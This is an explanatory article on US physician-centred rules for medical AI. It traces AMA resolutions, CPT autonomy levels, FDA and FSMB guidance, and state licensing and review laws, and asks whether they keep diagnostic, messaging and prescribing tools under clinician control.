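# Physician-centred rules for medical AI and whether they keep specialised tools under clinician control

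## Medical AI tools and what clinician control means

Physician-centred rules for medical AI are policies, laws and working arrangements that aim to keep a doctor in charge when software is used in a patient's care. Their best-known advocate in the United States is the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' society. The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists physicians and does not replace them. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that in June 2026 AMA delegates called for laws requiring tools that act with little or no supervision to work "at the direction of the treating physician". How far any such rule can succeed depends on the kind of tool, how much it does before anyone checks its work, and what "control" means, since the word covers several powers that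 different people can hold.

### One question, three tools

A woman with type 2 diabetes who has never had eye trouble might want to know whether the disease has begun to damage her eyes.

A patient might write to her doctor through the patient portal. At BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine, which share an electronic record system made by Epic, a feature named Augmented Response Technology reads the message and the relevant parts of her record, then drafts a reply. According to WashU IT, a physician or another member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft before anything is sent. AMA's *Never terse, always on* describes an arrangement in which staff handle most messages and the physician gets those that call for medical decisions beyond a nurse's level.

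A patient might have her eyes photographed at a primary care clinic that uses IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. An operator takes two pictures of each retina and sends them to a server. If the pictures are good enough, the program returns either a finding of more than mild disease, with advice to refer her to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with advice to rescreen in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first device on the US market to give a screening decision that no clinician also has to interpret, according to the official 2018 announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development. Under the device's label, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, physicians should still review the results and advise patients about referral. But they are passing on the software's finding, which nobody at the clinic has to check against the photographs.

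The third possibility is that she asks ChatGPT Health on her phone. The AI company OpenAI launched this product in January 2026, and it lets users connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". No clinician sees her question or the answer unless she takes them to an appointment, and she may conclude from the answer that she does not need one.

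The reply-drafter and the eye program are specialised medical AI tools, meaning their makers built or adapted them for a clinical task. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that can converse on any subject, including medicine. ChatGPT Health falls between the two. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians on how its models answer health questions and gave health conversations a separate space, but ChatGPT Health is still part of a general-purpose product. The term "direct-to-consumer" describes how a chatbot is used. A direct-to-consumer health chatbot is any chatbot, specialised or general, that a patient consults about health with no clinician involved. If the woman's doctor typed the same question into the same chatbot, the use would not be direct-to-consumer.

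### Degrees of autonomy

Two American scales grade how much a medical tool does on its own, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

The older one belongs to the billing system. US clinicians bill for their services with a code set named Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which an AMA panel maintains, and AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by the role its output plays in care. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data but derives no score or classification from them and draws no conclusion, so a physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score, that contributes to managing the patient, though still without an independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself. The appendix then divides autonomous software into three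 levels:

- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a professional must decide whether to implement or reject it.
- **Level II:** the software announces an action, and a professional has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it beforehand, for instance after an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action by itself and carries on unless a professional steps in. Oversight typically consists of checking, over many interventions, whether treatment is meeting its goals.

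If the doctor is unavailable, a Level I recommendation waits, while a Level II action goes ahead. This difference matters more for control than how capable the software is. It also makes the AMA's "autonomous" category too broad for assessing control, since a Level I tool cannot do anything until someone agrees. It is more useful to call a tool autonomous only if its output takes effect without a clinician's prior approval, and semiautonomous if it needs approval for only some cases or steps.

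Insulin dosing is at the most autonomous end of the scale. The US Food and Drug Administration says the dosing software in the iLet, an insulin device for people with diabetes, "independently determines and commands" changes in the background dose. The software adjusts the dose continually using readings from a glucose sensor. Requiring a doctor to approve each adjustment would defeat the purpose of the device.

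The second scale comes from a discussion paper on generative AI (AI that composes text or images) that the FDA released in August 2026. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists its four levels as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A heart-risk score is non-directive, while strongly urging someone to go to the emergency department is action-directing. A second axis grades the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, and advice on adjusting a background insulin dose ranks high even though it is only information. The scheme is tentative, as FDA's *Considerations for the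 Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the paper as a request for comment, not as guidance or a change of policy.

According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's output does not make it less directive, and a function meant for patients may rank as more consequential because patients cannot check what it tells them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the second point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), urging the agency not to presume higher risk simply because the user is a patient. The Chamber would focus on what stands between the output and a clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. By that standard, a tool that gathers points for a future visit differs from one that recommends changing a medicine today.

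I would say the Chamber has the better principle, except that the two positions so often lead to the same result. When the woman asks her phone about her eyes, nobody reviews the answer, and if it reassures her, that may be why she doesn't see a doctor.

 

The scales also classify the same tool differently. IDx-DR is autonomous in the AMA's terms because it reaches its own conclusion. On the FDA's axis, its advice to refer the patient seems to be action-directing information, the second of four steps. A chatbot's advice to see an eye specialist would be on the same step, even though only IDx-DR's advice reaches the woman through a clinic.

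### Approval before, review after

Prior approval means that a clinician accepts or changes each output before it takes effect. Retrospective review means that a clinician checks outputs, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. The point at which an output takes effect depends on the task. A drafted message takes effect when someone sends it, an insulin dose when the pump delivers it, and a chatbot's advice when the patient acts on it.

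Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for a decision the clinician makes. Federal law already exempts some of it from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that the software should let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. A signature alone would not amount to independent review, and a clinician who approves a draft without the time or information to question it has given prior approval in form only.

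Retrospective review has a different weakness, which is that a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a tool makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and a clinician reads a random 50, the chance of seeing even one error is about 40 per cent. Reading all 1,000 would find more, but every error would already have reached a patient. Later review can still reveal patterns in time to protect future patients, such as a tool that does badly with one group of patients or gets worse after an update. The FDA's discussion paper suggests sample-based review by clinicians for this kind of monitoring.

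### Four tests of control

People who say a clinician should control a tool have four powers in mind, including approval. A tool can give clinicians any one of these without the others.

Different parties decide who can use each tool. Federal law restricts the sale of IDx-DR to physicians or people acting on a physician's order, and the federal rule for its class, in the eCFR, defines it as a "prescription software device". BJC and WashU decided which of their staff would get the reply-drafter, and extended it to all outpatient providers. OpenAI decided who could use ChatGPT Health. At launch, it ran a waiting list and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

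**Who approves the output before it takes effect?** It matters both whether someone reviews the output and what that person's profession is. A nurse who edits and sends an AI-drafted reply meets a rule that requires review by a clinician, but not one that requires review by a physician.

**Who can stop or override the tool?** Rejecting one output and switching off the whole tool are separate powers. Any doctor can delete a bad draft, but the hospital usually decides whether to remove the drafting feature from the record system. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says physicians should "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients". To do so, they need to notice the failure and have some way to act on it.

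The AMA divides responsibility for harm between physicians and developers. Under its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024), physicians are ultimately responsible for selecting and using tools appropriately, while developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA's division is clear enough when a product is broken or a doctor chooses one carelessly, but much less clear when software writes a plausible wrong answer and a doctor approves it.

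The eye program passes the access test, because a physician must order it, but fails the approval test, because no clinician has to interpret the images. The results are reversed when a doctor puts a patient's question to a general-purpose chatbot and checks the answer before passing it on, because a clinician approves the output but the patient can also use the chatbot alone. With a Level III tool, a physician may be able to halt treatment at any time, even though nobody has settled who is responsible for the doses already given. Doctors perhaps most resent the opposite mismatch, in which they are responsible for a tool they don't control. A federal civil rights rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discrimination by clinical algorithms, and an employed doctor can owe that duty for a risk score that only the hospital can switch off. The AMA opposed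 the new liability that came with the rule.

### Who can bind whom

A rule also needs an author with power over the person it addresses. The main American bodies differ widely in this.

| Body | Whom it can bind | Means | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical society | Itself and, more loosely, its members | Policy, ethics code, lobbying | Hospitals, developers and non-members |
| State legislature | Clinicians, hospitals and companies active in the state | Statute | The state's borders and conflicting federal law |
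| State medical board | Physicians it licenses | Licence conditions, discipline | Companies and patients, who hold no medical licence |
| FDA | Makers of medical devices | Marketing authorisation, labelling, limits on sale | Software outside the legal definition of a device |
| Hospital | Its staff, and vendors under contract | Purchasing, log-in rights, internal rules | Tools that patients find for themselves |
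| Payer | Clinicians and hospitals that bill it | Conditions of coverage and payment | Tools for which nobody sends a bill |

The AMA has less power over medical AI tools than its public statements suggest. When its delegates set conditions for autonomous tools in June 2026, they directed the AMA to advocate for legislation and regulation. The AMA also has a less visible influence through billing codes. Its panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the autonomy scale, and the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes payers using the scale's terms to match coverage and payment to the software's clinical role.

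The FDA's row is the least settled. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The agency itself left open whether its existing powers cover the ideas in its discussion paper. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's January 2026 guidance on decision support covers only software for professionals. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's other digital health policies still apply to any patient-facing function that meets the definition of a device. Whether a function meets that definition depends heavily on the use its maker intends, so OpenAI's phrase about diagnosis and treatment has legal significance.

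Most of the table therefore doesn't apply to the woman with her phone. Her hospital did not supply the chatbot, no licensed physician is using it, and her insurer receives no claim. That leaves the state legislature, the FDA if the product counts as a device, and the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. In 2024, however, the AMA described the commission as generally under-resourced for such work.

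## What AMA policy requires and whom it binds

The conditions that AMA delegates set for autonomous tools in June 2026 created no new duties for hospitals, developers or doctors. The wording still matters because the AMA will take it to legislators, and it is much looser than the AMA's public statements about it.

### How a resolution becomes policy

The AMA's House of Delegates consists of physicians and medical students who represent state societies, specialty societies and other groups within the profession. It meets every June and November. A delegation that wants the AMA to take a position submits a resolution, with "whereas" clauses that give the reasons and "resolved" clauses that state what the AMA will do or support. Only the resolved clauses can become policy.

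A reference committee hears testimony and then advises the House to adopt the resolution, amend it, refer it for study, reject it or reaffirm existing policy. The House can ignore the advice. AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) covers 62 items from the June meeting. Delegates adopted one resolution, about corporate control of medical practices, that the committee had wanted to refer for study. They also departed from the committee's advice on AI.

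Adopted texts go into a policy database, where numbers beginning with H mark standing positions and numbers beginning with D mark directives to act. After each meeting, the AMA publishes a list of follow-up actions, and for some items the only action listed is updating the database. Under the rules in AMA's *Reference Committee B*, the collection of reports and resolutions for the June 2026 meeting, a policy normally lapses after ten years unless the House acts to keep it. Reaffirming a policy starts a new ten-year period, and a newer policy overrides an older one that contradicts it. Delegates reaffirmed the AMA's first AI policy in 2025, so it remains in effect until 2035.

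None of this binds anyone outside the association. The resolved clauses commit "our AMA" to advocate, study, support or oppose something. The AMA estimated the cost of carrying out a Texas resolution to ban independent medical AI at $10,000 to $50,000, which is a budget for lobbying.

### From 2018 to 2025

The early texts contain little about control. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a draft resolution from a private-practice physician, reprints the main ones in full.

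The first policy, H-480.940, dates from 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* traced the AMA's preferred term to a board report from May of that year. The policy commits the AMA to involving practising physicians in the design of AI tools and to promoting tools that are clinically validated, transparent and checked for bias. It also calls for "appropriate professional and governmental oversight" but does not elaborate, and it does not require a physician to approve a tool's output.

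A second policy, H-480.939, followed in 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* described a shift in focus from the design and evaluation of AI to its effects on patients' outcomes, physicians' satisfaction and costs. The policy does give physicians one kind of control, the freedom to refuse AI. The AMA opposes any payer, hospital or government making the use of AI a condition of licensure, payment or coverage, and it wants whoever mandates a tool to bear the liability if the mandate prevents doctors from avoiding harm. The policy also contains the clause that makes developers of autonomous systems liable for misdiagnosis, which the AMA would hardly have needed if it meant to forbid autonomous diagnosis.

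In November 2023 the AMA's Board of Trustees issued a broader set of principles on its own authority, covering oversight, disclosure, generative AI, liability and insurers' use of algorithms. The House took another year to agree. According to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*, delegates at the 2024 annual meeting intensely debated a report and two resolutions on AI, reached no consensus and postponed the decision until November. One of the resolutions would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, which the AMA's first AI policy had used six years earlier.

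The board report that the House adopted that November became H-480.931, which makes physician oversight something like a rule. Clinical decisions influenced by AI must have specified points at which a "qualified human" can intervene. The policy defines that person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The greater the potential for harm, the earlier the physician's judgement should come in. Another clause bars AI tools from creating records, communications or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's "consent and final review".

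The definition excludes nurse practitioners, even those whom state law allows to practise alone. The central sentence on human oversight has two qualifications. "With few exceptions", there "generally should be" a qualified human in the loop who can intervene or override the output. The policy does not list the exceptions.

In 2025 the House adopted D-480.954, a policy on explainability. Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools* presented it as a way to let physicians interpret an AI tool's output and act on it. Under the policy, clinical AI should be explainable and have safety and efficacy data, with only rare exceptions. Independent parties such as regulators or specialty societies, not developers, must judge whether a tool is explainable. Developers must still prove that an explainable tool works, for instance in a randomised trial. The policy would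 improve the quality of physicians' reviews, but it does not require that they get enough time to carry them out.

### Conditions in place of a ban

By spring 2026 several delegates thought these texts were too weak for the changes ahead. The preamble to Tyroch's resolution cites a Utah pilot that lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions independently, a bill in Congress on AI prescribing, and a model bill for an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider" from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas. Three resolutions, including Tyroch's (Resolution 246), reached the June meeting, and they differed on whether AI should ever hold a licence.

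| Text | What the AMA would seek | Licensing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 238 (Texas) | A ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care | Not addressed |
| Resolution 246 (Tyroch) | Model legislation declaring that AI will not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care | Model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling it |
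| Resolution 249 | Direct physician supervision of autonomous clinical AI, developed with physicians' input | Required, from "an appropriate body" |
| Committee's substitute | The Texas ban | Study |
| Text the House adopted | Five conditions on autonomous and semiautonomous tools | Study |

Resolution 246 was aimed at the Federation of State Medical Boards, an odd target because the federation is an association of the boards, and state legislatures hold the power to create a new kind of licence. Resolution 249 took nearly the opposite approach to licensing and would have allowed AI to hold a licence under supervision.

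The reference committee heard mixed testimony. Most speakers supported the aim of the resolutions and opposed sending them away for study, which they thought would delay action. The committee recommended the Texas ban. The House replaced it with a call for laws under which autonomous and semiautonomous tools must:

1. work as part of a team led by a physician, and be used "at the direction of the treating physician";
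2. respect continuity of care, including good practice when a patient moves from one provider to another;
3. have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective;
4. be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation;
5. adhere to existing AMA policy on AI.

The adopted text sets conditions under which autonomous tools may operate. It contains no prohibition, although it kept the Texas title, "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". In announcing the June policies, the AMA said they established that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". That description fits the rejected ban better than the conditions that replaced it.

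The five conditions cover the four powers of clinician control unevenly. The first gives the treating physician a say in whether a tool is used. None explicitly covers approving individual outputs or stopping a running tool, so both powers depend on the fifth condition and the 2024 policy behind it. On harm, the fourth condition requires only that suitable rules exist.

Delegates took up licensing again in November 2026. The AMA headlined the new policy "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", and in a separate release described a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. The policy goes against Resolution 249, at least on physicians' licences. It may matter less in practice than it sounds, because Utah let software renew prescriptions through a pilot project without having to call it a physician.

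In August, between the two meetings, the AMA published its framework on the physician's role. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that the Digital Medicine Society was its partner. The framework names five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and preparing future physicians. It is less strict about tasks than the House has been. The AMA says it does not aim to "preserve every task physicians perform today" and expects digital tools to redistribute work among physicians, other clinicians, patients and technology. Physicians would help decide which responsibilities stay with them and where human oversight remains essential. Control in this sense means having a say in how the profession divides its work, and physicians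 could have it even if a great many outputs were never seen by any of them. The AMA has also applied its general positions in comments to the FDA, a liability framework and a governance toolkit for hospitals.

The AMA writes more exact rules for insurers. Under its 2024 policy, when an insurer's automated system recommends denying or limiting care, a physician must review the case before the decision is final. That physician must hold an unrestricted licence in the patient's state and belong to the specialty that usually manages the condition, and the treating physician must have a chance to discuss the case first. In June 2026 delegates added demands that insurers disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history behind an adverse decision. They also called for audits at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially, as Henry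 reports. Part of this agenda is already law in Texas. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes Senate Bill 815, which the Texas Medical Association backed in 2025. The law bars insurers from using AI to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" and lets the state's insurance department audit their systems. The association needed the legislature because its own policies cannot bind insurers.

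### One signature, thousands of outputs

The wording on treatment is less exact. Its key phrase is "at the direction of the treating physician", but neither the June text nor the 2024 policy defines "direction". This gap matters most for standing orders, which a doctor signs in advance and others then carry out for any patient who meets the terms. Suppose a doctor signs one that lets software renew blood-pressure medicine whenever the patient's last reading was normal and the patient reports no side effects. Over a year, the software renews 5,000 prescriptions without anyone approving them individually.

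This arguably counts as direction, since people often direct work through general instructions. The June conditions also apply expressly to autonomous tools, which would not be autonomous if a physician had to approve every output. The drafting history supports this reading too, because the House had the phrase "direct physician supervision" before it in Resolution 249 and chose a looser one.

But the phrase also specifies "the treating physician." A company's medical director who signs for 5,000 strangers is directing the software without treating anybody. Whether the physician treats the patient is a better test than the number of outputs. The insulin device described earlier changes a patient's dose continually on a single prescription, and few people would deny that the prescribing doctor directed that treatment. Its thousands of outputs are all for one patient whom the doctor has examined,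 whereas the medical director signs for one output each for thousands of patients the director has never met.

The fifth condition is stricter still because it incorporates the 2024 policy, including its intervention points. A standing order could satisfy that policy if it named the cases in which the software must stop and hand over to the doctor, such as a new symptom or an abnormal kidney test. An order with no such stops would probably fail, even if the doctor could switch the software off at any time.

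Signing in bulk is harder to defend. A doctor who signs a whole batch of renewals that software prepared in the doctor's name has consented to them, but the 2024 policy also requires final review. Reviewing 5,000 renewals at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours. Oddly, the review clause is stricter when a doctor is involved, because it covers only content created on behalf of a physician and would not apply to software that issued renewals on its own authority.

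Under the AMA's terms, a standing order can count as direction if the doctor treats the patients, the risk is low and the order has real stopping points, but a mass signature should not count. The AMA has not ruled on either, and the answer could easily change if the policy were turned into a statute. A legislature is unlikely to write "adhere to AMA policy" into law, since that would let a private association define legal duties. Without that fifth condition, the law would also lose the intervention points and the final review, and most standing orders would meet a bare requirement of "direction".

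### What other societies ask for

The Texas Medical Association still has a policy opposing AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, a position the House declined to adopt. Philip Bernard, who chairs its technology committee, told Pierce that a physician must be "actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making". A standing order would have trouble meeting that requirement.

The American Academy of Family Physicians wanted the AMA to study the question further before adopting any policy. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a MedPage Today report, quotes the academy's speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, as saying that the academy "supports using AI where physicians can verify the output". This standard is in one way more demanding than the AMA's, since a physician can direct a tool without being able to check its output. Seliby Perkins also objected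 to the Utah pilot, arguing that renewing medicines for conditions such as diabetes and depression is more than an administrative transaction.

Other bodies differ mainly over who the responsible human should be. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the term "augmented intelligence" in a 2019 statement, and its 2025 revision calls for a physician in the loop. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, says in its 2024 position paper that AI should complement, not supplant, the decision-making of "physicians and other clinicians". The American Nurses Association, in a 2022 statement, treats AI as an adjunct to a nurse's knowledge and skill and holds nurses accountable for their own practice even when a system fails. A nurse who checks an AI recommendation is therefore a responsible professional under the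 nurses' statement but not a qualified human under the AMA's 2024 definition.

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than most doctors. In a 2020 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America argued that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Better testing could in principle answer that objection, but it would not remove the "at the direction of the treating physician" requirement.

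### Safety or territory

That difference adds to the suspicion that physician-led rules protect physicians. Any rule that reserves work for a licensed profession also protects that profession's income and standing, and the AMA makes the same demand of human competitors. At the June 2026 meeting, delegates updated a directive that opposes letting advanced practice nurses at the Department of Veterans Affairs work independently, outside "physician-led teams". The board also advised keeping an older directive that opposes letting laboratory scientists with PhDs authorise what the AMA regards as the practice of medicine. On this view, software is the latest rival without a medical licence, and the AMA had decided how to respond before there was much evidence about AI.

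The AMA's definition of a qualified human depends on whether the reviewer is a physician, which gives the objection some support. If safety were the only concern, one would expect the AMA to ask whether a reviewer catches errors, and to accept a nurse or pharmacist who did.

In an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors challenged the safety argument. They argued that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. The piece doesn't discuss motives, but if they are right, a rule that benefits doctors would harm patients, and the AMA would need a justification other than safety.

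John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to Owens by asking whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. Most people wouldn't, but an emergency is among the hardest cases for AI, and the *JAMA* article did not predict that AI would be ready for every kind of care. Whyte also said that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". However, the title of the AMA's directive on laboratory scientists declares that diagnosing disease and interpreting diagnostic tests constitute the practice of medicine. Whyte did not quite contradict that policy, because performing a test is different from interpreting one, but the *JAMA* article was about diagnosis, which the AMA explicitly claims for physicians.

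Delegates made better arguments on the floor. Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, passed on another delegate's account of an AI program that reported an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed badly controlled diabetes. HbA1c measures average blood sugar, and a result of 11.2 would support that diagnosis, but the number was really the patient's haemoglobin, a different blood test. A doctor who looked at the original result would probably have seen the mix-up at once. The anecdote is second-hand and doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it illustrates the kind of error a reviewer is there to catch.

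Leanna Knight, a resident physician from Rhode Island, warned that health systems might deploy AI mostly in underserved communities, so that vulnerable patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a doctor. This worry about fairness is serious and has nothing to do with doctors' incomes. Its weakness is that some of those patients have no doctor now. The Texas resolution acknowledges that AI can expand access in rural and underserved areas, and for a patient without a treating physician, a rule requiring that physician's direction could mean no care from either the tool or a doctor. Knight also said that AI might one day be more efficient than physicians and that this would not justify giving up "the humanity of being someone's doctor". Patients may well agree, but critics who suspect a territorial motive will notice that no trial result could overturn this argument.

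In October 2026 the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Bruce (2026) reports its central claim in the title, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. If a tool can earn clinical authority, then good enough results should at some point release it from the treating physician's direction. The June conditions do not allow this, because they require both evidence of safety and a physician's direction, however strong the evidence becomes.

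## State licensing law and federal device rules

American law splits the power to turn the AMA's conditions into legal duties between the states and the federal government. The states decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which medical devices a company may sell. Supervising a tool involves both a person and a product, so each government has only part of the authority needed for a complete rule.

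### What counts as practising medicine

A state licensing law defines the practice of medicine, reserves it for licence holders, sets the requirements for a licence and penalises anyone who practises without one. New York's Education Law defines the practice as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, injury or physical condition, and makes unlicensed practice a felony. An applicant needs a medical education, supervised experience, passing exam results and good moral character, and must normally be at least 21.

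Software can't meet those terms, and outdated wording is only part of the reason. A licence protects the public partly because its holder can lose it. A careless doctor risks losing a career that took a decade or more to build. That threat can't deter a program, and its maker may treat a penalty as a business cost. For similar reasons, many states bar ordinary corporations from practising medicine through employed doctors, usually with exceptions for hospitals.

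Nobody reads these definitions as outlawing every machine that diagnoses, although their literal wording would. An automated defibrillator in an airport, for example, analyses a person's heart rhythm and determines whether to advise a shock, and states have encouraged bystanders to use it even though they may have no medical training. The legal risk becomes serious when someone offers the public individual medical judgements as a service, and it is far from clear when a chatbot's maker starts doing that.

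The law limits prescribing more firmly than diagnosis. Under federal drug law, a pharmacist needs an order from a "practitioner licensed by law" before dispensing a prescription drug, so pharmacists should refuse an unlicensed prescriber's orders. A chatbot's diagnosis can reach the patient without any such check. This is probably why the argument over licensing AI is mostly about prescriptions, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm.

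Critics of AI prescribing say existing law may already forbid it. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national association of state medical boards. They asked it to urge its members to oppose AI prescription renewals until regulators had reviewed the systems' legality and safety. They warned that such tools might be crossing from support "into the unauthorized practice of medicine". They argued that a renewal can require a judgement about overdue laboratory tests, new side effects or a drug that another doctor has added.

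The groups want diagnoses, treatment recommendations and prescriptions to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has looked at the particular patient's circumstances. They also want boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject AI output. If those records showed that a doctor had approved 5,000 renewals and rejected none, a board would have reason to ask whether the doctor had read them.

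### What a medical board can do

If a doctor signs AI-written prescriptions unread and one harms a patient, the state medical board can demand the records and question the doctor. Depending on what it finds, it can reprimand the doctor, order training, restrict the doctor's practice, or suspend or revoke the licence. It does not need to prove that the software was defective, because the doctor is at fault for signing a prescription without reading it.

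A state medical board has much less power over the company that wrote the software than over a doctor, because the company has no medical licence to suspend. Some boards can fine unlicensed practitioners or order them to stop, while others must refer the case to a prosecutor or the state's attorney general. Either route requires proof that the company itself practised medicine. A company can make this harder to prove by putting a licensed doctor nominally in charge, because the board then has an obvious person to discipline and the company can say the doctor was the one practising.

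California has closed part of this gap. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from developing or deploying AI products that use terms or phrases implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Each prohibited use counts as a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards have jurisdiction, so they can now pursue software companies. However, the law does not require a doctor to check what the product recommends.

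Medical licensing boards also have only the powers that legislatures leave them. In April 2026, Utah's board called for the state to suspend its prescription-renewal pilot, but the state's AI office went ahead with it anyway. In their letter, Public Citizen and its allies argued that technology officials should defer to licensing boards on clinical matters. That may be good policy, but a legislature that creates a licence requirement can also create exceptions to it.

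### The federation's guidance

The FSMB cannot discipline anyone. Its policies guide state medical boards, which decide cases under their own states' laws. Its main text on AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which its delegates adopted in April 2024 and which its *Public Policy Compendium* still listed in September 2026.

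Two lawyers at the firm Orrick noted in an analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, that the federation represents 71 medical and osteopathic boards and that members of nine boards sat on the committee that drafted the policy. The policy makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any resulting harm. It also treats "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" as a violation of professional duty.

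Taken literally, that sentence is stricter than the AMA's requirement of a treating physician's "direction". A doctor who signs a standing order and never sees the individual renewals has applied judgement to the order, but not to each output. The federation's wording seems to forbid this, along with most of what makes a tool autonomous. But its delegates adopted the text in 2024, when they were thinking mainly of software that advises doctors, and I doubt many boards would discipline a doctor for prescribing an insulin pump.

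The federation calls for more scrutiny the more closely a tool imitates the practice of medicine, with administrative tasks at the low end of risk and clinical decision support at the high end. It says doctors should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from a recommendation. It also warned boards against over-regulation, and suggested that not using a tool that provides better care might fall below professional standards. A doctor could in principle be at fault for ignoring AI or for relying on it too readily.

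In its 2024 text, the federation anticipated the present dispute by advising boards to review their state's definition of the practice of medicine so that it covers those who provide care, "human or otherwise". A wider definition would make it easier to show that whoever runs an unsupervised diagnostic service is practising medicine without a licence, though it would not give the machine itself a licence.

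In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. The group was to concentrate on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026). The group's remit included services sold directly to patients and the state "sandboxes" that suspend ordinary rules for a trial. The federation has since called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). Landi expects major consequences for the companies that build such tools if boards adopt the recommendations. Adoption is far from certain,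 and some of the changes would probably need legislation as well.

### State laws that call for human review

State legislatures introduced about 250 bills on health AI across 34 states between January and June 2025, according to a consultant quoted in *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation* (Robeznieks, 2025). They introduced more than 280 in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 of those by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Most concern matters such as telling patients about AI or limiting insurers' use of it, rather than a clinician's review. Three laws, from California, Texas and Illinois, do address review, and each sets a different requirement.

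California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI produced it, and instructions for reaching a human. A provider can omit both if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. The state enforces the law through its existing powers over licensed facilities and, for doctors, through the medical boards.

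California lets a clinic send unreviewed AI-written messages as long as it labels them. If a nurse reviews a message, it needs no label. Replies drafted by the tool at BJC and WashU would need no label, because a member of the care team checks every draft.

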